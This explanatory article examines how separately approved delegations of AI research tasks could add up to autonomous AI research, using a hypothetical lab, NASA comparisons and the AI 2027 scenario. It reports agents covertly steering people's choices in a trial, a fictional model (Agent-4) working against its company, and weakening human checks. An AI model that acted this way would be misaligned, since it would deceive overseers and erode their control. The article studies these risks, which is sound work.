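# How AI research tasks delegated one at a time can add up to autonomous AI research

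## What is autonomous AI research, and how could it arrive without a decision?

Autonomous AI research is research on artificial intelligence that AI systems carry out themselves, from picking a question to training and testing a better model, without needing people to keep it going. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, reports having it as of late 2026. But at both companies, agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own, writing and running code) now do a growing number of research tasks that people used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as a trend that, taken far enough, ends in a system that can design its own successor.

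People hand over each of these tasks for its own reason, usually a mundane one. For example, an engineer gives an agent a crashing training job because the agent will find the fault within hours. The engineer is not deciding whether AI should run AI research. The question is whether enough handovers like this could amount to that decision.

### From a question to a new model

The research pipeline is the chain of steps that produces a better AI system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four kinds of activity: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which feed the next round of ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives a more detailed breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the database economists use to break American jobs into tasks.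 Epoch AI's version for AI research has six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and over sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run for signs of trouble.

One Anthropic project from April 2026 passes through nearly all of this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, began with a question that people chose: how do you train a strong AI model when its only teacher is a weaker one? It is a small stand-in for the day when people must supervise systems smarter than themselves. To design the experiment they picked two small models and a task, which was to say which of two chatbot replies is the better one. The weak model labels the training examples, making mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The researchers also fixed the score. Let *w* be the weak teacher's test result, *c* the result the strong model reaches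 when it trains on the correct answers, and *s* its result with the method on trial. Then

performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

so that 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the bad labels cost it nothing.

Nine agents running Claude, Anthropic's family of models, took over from there. They proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the training and posted their findings to a shared forum. One of their methods is based on the idea that some of a weak teacher's labels are more likely to be wrong than others. It estimates each label's chance of being wrong from how confident the teacher was and whether the strong model favors the same label. It then corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and uses the newly trained model to estimate the errors again. This method scored 0.78, and the agents' best score was 0.97. Two of the human authors had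 reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning older methods.

In this loop, the agents repeatedly interpreted results and chose what to try next, mostly without people. People still made some of the choices. On a set of maths problems, the agents found that the most frequent answer was often right. Picking that answer earns a good score but reveals nothing about weak teachers, and the researchers kept the maths data out of the main search because of shortcuts like this. Agents that picked their own starting points also clustered around a few ideas, and they did better when each was assigned a different direction to start from.

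The remaining steps are training the new model and testing it. The researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production-model infrastructure, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected that the signal they had extracted from the model was too weak, and named other ways of extracting it that they had not tried. These last steps are much bigger for a flagship model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists writing evaluations, building infrastructure to test an idea at scale, catching bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merging the winning ideas into the main training run. A failure at any of these can delay everything else.

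### Performing, checking and directing

At each step a person can do the work, check it, or set its direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar division between doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. Decisions include choosing questions and experiments, as well as what the report calls authorisation, which means approving or rejecting something costly or hard to undo, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model.

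AI can easily take on some of these roles while people keep others. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs before it is merged, so AI does the work and checks it while a person says what the code is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

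People can build checks into the set-up in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each agent writes up its proposed method as a short paper, a monitor must approve the code before training starts, and a separate evaluator prevents the agent from accessing the test data. Checks can also provide less oversight than they appear to. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A person who approves code changes without being able to follow them does not meet that definition.

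Direction-setting means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to stop. The skill it requires is called research taste. This role is harder to define than the others because it has layers, which Anthropic illustrates with the stages of a career. A new employee is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one is asked why the network slows under load and must work out how to find the cause, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic also writes that direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played in the weak-to-strong project. Yet the agents designed every experiment, and Pistillo and colleagues count the choice of experiments as part of direction-setting. People still controlled the top layer, the problem and the score, but had handed over much of the layer below. The claim that humans still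 set the direction is therefore of little use unless it specifies the layer.

Epoch AI's taxonomy gives each task an automation level from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. In August 2026, Anthropic put about a quarter of its AI research and development at level 4 and none of the work it measured at level 5. Each level applies to one kind of task, so high levels on many tasks do not show whether those tasks connect.

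### Delegation, self-improvement and de facto autonomy

Delegation means letting an AI system do a research task that a person used to do, whether or not a person checks the result. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark writes that delegating takes confidence that the other party is skilled and can work alone in line with your intentions. People mostly build this confidence on one kind of task at a time, which may be why they delegate research piece by piece.

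Recursive self-improvement goes further, with AI systems designing and building their own successors, which then do the same. The developers' public targets point towards it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher, which could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

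De facto autonomous AI research is AI research that would continue much the same without its human participants, whatever their formal role. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, uses a similar definition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much progress at the leading company would slow if it fired all its technical staff. What Pistillo and colleagues call complete Handoff, by contrast, requires AI agents to have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without human involvement.

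If a laboratory's director signs off every release but always follows the agents' recommendations, the laboratory has not completed Handoff, because the director still holds the authority. It may well be autonomous de facto, though. The difference matters because someone has to decide to grant authority, whereas a laboratory can come to depend less on its staff without any such decision.

### Two meanings of "without a decision"

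"Without a decision" can mean that no single approval covers all of the delegation, even though everyone involved may be paying attention. One manager lets agents write experiment code, another lets them watch training runs overnight, and a third stops reading the summaries of routine results. Each could defend their own choice, but nobody with the power to refuse ever considers all of the choices together.

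Or it can mean that the change happens and nobody notices. Cotra gives a reason to expect this at first, which is that no company would try handing its research to agents as soon as they were barely good enough to do it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company-wide average would hide the change if people had some small part in most of the work while AI led every task in one line of research. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* claims that AI already improves itself, through thousands of tools that each make research a little easier, and that people have yet to recognise it. That stretches the term a long way, because a tool that saves a researcher an hour has not made the researcher dispensable.

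Either meaning can be true without the other. A company could publish exact monthly figures on delegation and still never make a decision about the total. Its board could also adopt full automation as a written goal, and the company could then fail to notice the month it reached that goal.

One company may have decided to pursue autonomous AI research even though the field as a whole has not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this does not make a great acceleration the right collective action, and that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed".

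### Why plans for safe AI raise the question

Much of the interest in gradual delegation comes from people trying to make advanced AI safe. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and several plans would have AI do a large part of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that if AI models now help to build their successors, alignment work needs similar help to keep up. Wen and colleagues give a more practical reason. They have more promising directions than researchers, and working on well-specified problems leaves them less time for the vaguer ones that most need human judgement.

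A simple version of the plan is to wait until an AI can replace a top researcher, then ask it to solve alignment. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says he thinks this is a bad plan because nobody would have good reason to trust such a system with so much, the request is far too vague, and people could not tell a good solution from a bad one unless they had already worked out how to judge it.

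Hobbhahn would rather hand over each kind of safety work separately, to the earliest AI that can meaningfully help with it. Technical work on testing and monitoring models can be handed over before threat modelling, which is working out how an AI system might cause harm. Similarly, what Hobbhahn calls "pipeline automation", in which the AI runs procedures that people designed, can come before "research automation", in which it also supplies ideas. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, proposes starting with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and using a great deal of it to help automate the rest safely.

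Delegating research one task at a time is attractive because nobody has to certify an AI as a "human-level researcher". The AI can be tested on each task separately. Hobbhahn expects research automation to progress from well-scoped projects of thirty minutes to projects of four hours, then eight or more, and eventually to projects lasting months, in which the AI makes almost all the decisions and so works autonomously.

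*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in terms of what people do. Early on, people set the targets and research directions, and assemble the evidence on whether the next model is safe. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and increasingly write the safety assessments, while people evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. In the plan the paper describes, people explicitly decide to hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks. By then, though, the decision might only formalize an arrangement that had been in place for some time.

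Calling the delegated work "alignment" does not limit the delegation either. OpenAI remarks that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It seems about as plausible that an automated alignment researcher can also be an automated AI researcher, because both jobs consist largely of proposing experiments on models, running them and reading the results.

The main claim is that developers who delegate research tasks one at a time, each for a good reason, can end up with AI research that is autonomous in practice, even though nobody approved it as a whole.

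One doubt is that the delegated tasks may not add up to autonomous research, because AI can be far more autonomous at some than at others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model, found such a gap between running experiments and designing learning algorithms. Human judgement may also stay essential, above all in forming ideas, where *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role. Finally, companies may be pursuing autonomous research deliberately rather than drifting into it. OpenAI has publicly set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

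## How do separately approved tasks add up to a whole research pipeline?

A manager who is thinking of letting agents write experiment code will usually ask whether agents write it well enough. The manager is less likely to ask what the laboratory will look like after five colleagues have made similar choices. According to the accumulation argument, a series of such approvals can leave AI running the whole research pipeline. The argument has four premises:

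1. The laboratory judges each task separately and assumes that the rest of its work will stay as it is.
2. The case for delegating a task often relies on a person at a later step, who would catch mistakes.
3. The laboratory later delegates that person's step too, on the same reasoning.
4. No approval ever concerns the pipeline as a whole.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to progress in roughly this order: it first speeds people up, then handles sub-tasks while people keep the high-level direction, and finally runs complete research cycles.

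Anthropic's automated code reviewer partly illustrates the second and third premises. Human review had become a bottleneck, and the company had good reason to trust the automated reviewer because a retrospective test showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers still review code, but anyone who accepted AI-written code because an engineer would read all of it closely may now have less reason to accept it.

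The logical point is easier to see with a little notation. Let P(D) mean "it is acceptable to delegate the tasks in set D while people do all the others". A laboratory with *n* tasks might have good evidence for each of

P({1}), P({2}), …, P({*n*})

but P({1, 2, …, *n*}) does not follow. Similarly, either of two pilots can safely take a nap while the other flies, but they can't both nap at once.

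A careful laboratory can avoid this mistake by having approvers consider everything it has already delegated each time they approve a new task. The approvals then establish P({1}), P({1, 2}), and so on up to the full set. This reasoning is valid, and whoever signs the last approval is deciding about the whole pipeline, even if the form describes only the last task. The accumulation argument therefore depends on both a long series of approvals and approvers who look only at the new task, without rechecking what the earlier approvals relied on.

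### Six approvals in one year

Imagine a laboratory that starts the year with people at every step and then makes six approvals.

| Month | What agents may now do | Why this seemed safe | When the reason stopped being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Write the code for experiments | A researcher reads all code before it runs | March |
| March | Review and approve that code | An engineer watches every training run and would notice odd behaviour | May |
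| May | Watch training runs and restart failed ones | A researcher goes through the raw results | July |
| July | Analyse all test results and write summaries | The person who designed the experiment would question a strange summary | September |
| September | Choose and design the next experiments | A team lead decides which methods go into the next model | November |
| November | Add methods that pass a set of tests to the next model | People examine the finished model's test results before release | July, four months before the approval |

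Each approver reasonably assumed that someone later in the pipeline would notice if the agents got something wrong. For the first five approvals, this was true at the time. The approver in November relied on the release team, without knowing that since July the team had been reading agents' summaries instead of the results themselves.

Suppose that in December an agent writes a bug into the scoring code, so that some wrong answers count as right. The AI reviewer misses it and the training run looks normal. The agent that analyses the results reports an improvement, so another agent designs follow-up experiments around it. The method passes its tests, which use the same scoring code, and goes into the next model. The laboratory's director reads a favourable summary and approves the release. At the start of the year, people at six steps would have had a chance to catch this bug.

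The December laboratory isn't necessarily worse than the January one. The AI reviewer might catch far more bugs than the engineers did, and the agents watching training runs don't get tired at night. But nobody has assessed the December arrangement. The laboratory's six assessments covered six other arrangements, each involving more people.

### What keeps the approvals coming

A laboratory that has approved one task doesn't have to approve the next, so the argument also needs a reason why it would. One reason is that human steps take up a larger share of the total time as agents speed up everything else. Suppose a project has five steps of two days each, and agents make a step almost instant. Delegating the first step cuts the project from ten days to eight. Delegating the fourth cuts it from four days to two, which doubles the speed. Pistillo and colleagues also conclude that each handover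 brings a larger gain than the last, so a laboratory gives up more each time by holding back. They cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. This figure probably overstates the delay to research, since a session can sit idle while its user does other work. Still, with so much waiting, a manager could come to see the remaining human checks mainly as delays.

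Anthropic reports that agents can now hand hours of work to other agents, so permission for one agent to run a project may also come to cover work that the approver never considered. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report how much computing power agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion. An agent with more computing power can run more and larger experiments, and start more sub-agents, before it needs approval.

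Competition adds to the pressure. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) expect that once agents can automate a company's internal research work, market pressure may lead it to delegate most of its software research. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that firms of all kinds that insist on strict human oversight would probably fall behind those willing to give AI more control. Both papers base these claims on incentives, not measurements. Anthropic's position fits them fairly well. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and says that stopping alone would accomplish much less.

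Finally, people who stop doing a task get worse at it, which makes an approval hard to take back. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that people less involved in AI research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of expertise can start before automation, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

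Nobody seems to have measured this loss among AI researchers, but there are anecdotes. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". To undo its March approval in December, the invented laboratory would need engineers who could still review code, and enough of them to keep up with the amount agents now write.

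### Comparisons with other gradual changes

The accumulation argument resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. Similarly, delegating one more task never seems to turn a laboratory run by people into one run by AI. The paradox helps explain why people may find no obvious place to stop delegating, and why they might disagree about which month the change happened in.

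But research tasks, unlike grains of sand, are not interchangeable. Removing the last person who reads raw results makes a definite difference, as tracing a bug through the pipeline would show. A laboratory can also choose where to draw a line, as countries do with the voting age, even if a slightly different line would have been just as good.

The loss of NASA's space shuttle Challenger is a closer comparison. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather, which engineers had warned could weaken the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case expecting to find managers breaking rules. She found instead that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making structure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers had seen the O-ring problem on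 earlier flights and made fixes, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment" without misconduct, a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after a piece of foam struck its wing. When a first decision leads to no obvious failure, it becomes a precedent, and later decisions build on it. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Every launch also went through a formal, adversarial review with four tiers, but the review approved flight after flight because its senior members depended on the project groups for engineering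 analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the way the organisation passed information upwards made the problem look less serious to the people responsible for oversight, even though nobody was hiding it.

Vaughan's account of NASA is the best available explanation of how careful people who follow procedure can reach an outcome they would not have chosen, but it fits delegation less well in some ways. NASA kept making the same decision about a known flaw, whereas a laboratory makes a series of different decisions, and there may be no flaw. The eroded seals were a warning, but an agent's success at a task is real evidence that it can do that task. Vaughan was also explaining two disasters, and she acknowledges that hindsight draws attention to what went wrong and away from the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented.

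*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of accumulation to the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover, whereas people usually imagine one sudden catastrophe. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, security breaches and economic upheaval leave the world unable to cope with a cyberattack on power grids on three continents.

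What she calls the "risk fragmentation problem" applies to delegation. When people assess different kinds of risk separately, dangers can build up in the gaps between the assessments, and the six approvals leave such gaps. The rest of her hypothesis applies poorly, because delegating a task is usually a benefit rather than a small harm, and a pipeline can come to run without people even if there is never a trigger or a collapse. She also considers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to track. This is a serious problem for a whole society but a much smaller one for a laboratory, which could record its approvals in a spreadsheet.

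*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human work and thought. Soldiers can refuse orders and workers can strike, but this only gives them influence while they are needed. If AI replaces them, institutions could gradually stop serving people, even while each AI system does what its users ask. Researchers can similarly check a laboratory by objecting to a project or refusing to work on it, but by December the invented laboratory could carry on without them.

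The paper is about whole societies, though, and mentions research only as a domain where similar arguments could apply. Unlike an economy, a company has someone in charge, a chief executive who can cancel all six approvals. The comparison works better for the whole industry, where no one company can stop the others.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice the change and fight it. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative path allows for local recoveries, but it is a good objection to any account in which each approval leads smoothly to the next. Staff can resist, and a manager can withdraw an agent's permissions after a bad incident. Pistillo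 et al. cite an open statement on pacing frontier AI, signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of the companies building it. The pressures towards delegation are therefore best read as tendencies.

### Where the argument can fail

The second premise doesn't hold for every task. When agents rewrite training code to run faster and the new version must pass fixed correctness checks, the case for delegation relies mostly on those checks. Delegating later steps doesn't weaken that case, as long as the agents can't change the checks. The argument is strongest for work that only a knowledgeable person can judge, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real.

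If the laboratory reviews its approvals together, the fourth premise fails. The laboratory might still delegate everything, but it would do so by deliberate decision. It would have to record what each approval relied on. Before giving the July approval, reviewers would check which earlier approvals relied on a researcher reading the raw results, and they would find the May approval. The Columbia investigators recommended a comparable change. NASA's office for integrating the parts of the shuttle had not covered the orbiter, the part with the wings. The investigators wanted the office to cover it so that anyone assessing loose foam on the fuel tank would also consider what the foam might hit.

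Reviewers also need a description of autonomous AI research to compare the laboratory with. *ZGCM-1* provides one in the top level of its scale, where AI identifies research objectives and coordinates improvement across the stages of research without routine human direction.

NASA's experience is also a reason not to expect too much of joint review, because its launch review brought the different assessments together and approved them. A laboratory's reviewers would be in a similar position if they relied entirely on summaries written by agents. The Columbia investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. After Challenger, a presidential commission had called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities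 they oversaw.

A rule requiring human approval would not be enough either. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without "explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. The invented laboratory gets explicit human approval six times. To prevent separately approved tasks from adding up to a whole pipeline, the rule would have to require someone to approve the combined arrangement.

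There is some reason to think companies would face the question directly. Clymer and colleagues believe the growing automation of AI development is "unlikely to catch developers off guard". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, describing the choice to let AI systems train themselves as "the biggest decision yet". If a company's leaders treat it that way, the fourth premise is false for that company. But they would need an occasion to make the decision, and in the example the director never receives a proposal to let AI run the research.

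The laboratory could also refuse to delegate one step, which would make the third premise false for that step. How much this helps depends on the step. If a researcher always reads the raw results, they can still catch mistakes from the January, March and May approvals. Reserving only the director's signature on releases would help much less.

The person at the reserved step also has to exercise some judgement. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was probably smaller than that figure suggests. For decisions reserved for people, Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the agents' real ones and counting how many the person rejects, since a director who approved all the flawed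 ones would not be much of a safeguard.

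## How do published scenarios describe the handover?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of a company handing its research to AI, is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable agents of mid-2025 to AI that is far better than people at all mental work by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. They and their co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

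### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define the four levels of AI ability that OpenBrain reaches:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers, on 5% of the company's computing power | March 2027 | 5 |
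| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the best human AI researcher's whole job, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the company's median researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best human professional by a similarly large margin at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

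A progress multiplier of 5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. AI 2027 estimates that these account for about half of AI progress. Computing power grows no faster than usual in the story, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times as fast.

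A superhuman coder can't run AI research on its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and discuss what to try next. In their main case, top scientists direct large teams of agents at this stage.

To go from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, an AI therefore mostly needs to get better at setting direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already good enough at this, or very nearly, a 55% chance that it needs new training exercises to learn what it lacks, and a 30% chance that someone has to solve a scientific problem first, such as how to make AI learn from less data. In the last two cases, they expect that people working without AI would need about four years to close the gap. Their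 median across all three cases, with AI helping, is about four months.

The authors acknowledge that these figures rely substantially on intuition, and the uncertainty grows with each step. They estimate that people would need 19 years, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years, to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, a step that takes three months in the story.

### What is left for people to do

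OpenBrain's staff lose their roles in stages. In early 2026, an AI called Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50% faster, but it works like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. By January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. Its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists, so each human researcher starts managing a team of agents, and the pace of progress triples.

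Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies and keeps its engineers to manage them. It also has the agents build training exercises for the skills they still lack, including research taste. Here, delegating one task directly helps automate the next. This link is stronger than any in the accumulation argument, where each approval only makes the next one more tempting.

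By June most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging their agents. The best researchers still add some taste and planning, but when they suggest an idea, the agents often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The multiplier is now 10, and removing all the people would halve the pace of research.

By that measure, OpenBrain's research is not yet autonomous de facto, since losing half its speed is a large loss. However, half of a tenfold speedup is still fivefold, so the agents alone would improve algorithms about five times as fast as the staff would without AI.

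In September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 speeds up research 50-fold and people can barely follow the work. The scenario compares their position to that of OpenBrain's board of directors. The comparison fits because a board keeps its authority even when it knows little about the company's daily work. OpenBrain's staff can likewise order the agents to stop, even though the agents can do the research without them.

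### Where someone makes a choice

These are the explicit choices in the story that bear most directly on OpenBrain's research, set against the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027:

| When | Who chooses | The choice | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain | Focus on AI that speeds up AI research | Before |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain | Keep Agent-2 from the public and use it for internal research | Before |
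| February 2027 | US President | Hold off on nationalising OpenBrain, but tighten its security | Before |
| May 2027 | US government | Enforce security clearances, which push out some staff | Before |
| June 2027 | OpenBrain | Keep training the current AI instead of starting giant new training runs | Before |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain | Release a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public | Before |
| August 2027 | White House | Put winning the race with China first, and plan for an emergency shutdown | Same month |
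| September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Whether to shelve Agent-4, as the safety team asks; they hesitate | After |
| October 2027 | White House | Set up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives | After |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee | Whether to stop using Agent-4 | After |

The Chinese government makes choices of its own before August, including pooling its companies' AI research and stealing Agent-2.

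In 2025, OpenBrain's leaders deliberately set out to automate as much of their research as they can, because they want to beat China and their American competitors. They never decide at what point to stop and reconsider. Trust in the AIs then grows with use. Staff become less sceptical of Agent-3's strategic advice as it builds a good record on short-term decisions, and Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity because it is so good at hacking.

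An outside check also fails. OpenBrain had agreed to show new models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the models doing the research.

September is the first time in AI 2027 that anyone who could stop the agents has to decide whether to let them keep running the research. That month, the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. By then the whole project depends on Agent-4, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind. The scenario has two endings from this point, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races ahead. People still have a real choice in October, but they would give up much more by stopping the agents than they would have in January.

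### How the authors' dates have moved

When the authors published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but most of them expected it to take longer. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the median date for the superhuman coder was 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic and 2033 for a group of professional forecasters.

The dates then moved later, partly because of a bug in how the model handled partly capable AI. If the progress multiplier started at 1.1 and was due to reach 8.5 with the superhuman coder, it should have been 1.87 halfway there, but the code made it 3.06. This made the model's median date about nine months too early. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before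 that point. Both corrections concern how much AI speeds up research when it can do only some of the tasks, which is hard to measure even inside a company.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, after new models completed longer tasks than expected. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers.

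By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had a method they liked better than extrapolating task lengths. They estimated how much AI speeds up coding and assumed that the gain over no AI doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* the speed-up from an automated coder, and *d* the doubling time, then

months to wait = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

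Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which give 21 months and a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on *u*, for which the evidence is poor. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought were too low, and Anthropic employees had reported about 4 in a survey. Using 1.2 in the formula adds about a year, and using 4 subtracts eight months. After weighing this method against others, the three authors gave medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

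The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of OpenBrain. In August, this had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

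They checked this with several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 and one to mid-2028. For example, extending the recent rise in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027. Much of the data comes from one company, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. METR also said that it would not be surprised by a true rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The authors could not determine why their earlier model had been so wrong.

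Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people hadn't believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace, and were now correcting for that. If so, the sudden jump in November happened partly because forecasters were late to change their minds, rather than because the technology changed then.

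The new forecast is for the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone that falls a little short of de facto autonomy. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. OpenBrain has probably passed that point in June, even though its staff still double its speed. Cotra uses a stricter test, which is how much progress would slow if the company fired its technical staff.

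### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026, Anthropic described three ways AI development might go, without giving dates. In one, progress stalls, either because more computing power and data don't produce good judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

In another scenario, AI does most of the work while people continue to set directions and judge results. An organisation of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future. Its staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so they spend more of their attention choosing between them.

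The last scenario is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress would depend on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people would mostly oversee a "virtual lab" run by AI and verify its work. Anthropic calls this plausible if current trends continue and AI develops the ingenuity to produce new ideas.

The last two futures differ in whether AI needs people to set direction. Anthropic says the outcome will depend partly on people's choices, but it doesn't describe a decision that would take a company from one future to the other. It suggests that research taste may be an ability like any other, which AI lacks for a time and then acquires. In that case, a company could move between the two futures gradually, as its researchers overruled their agents less and less often.

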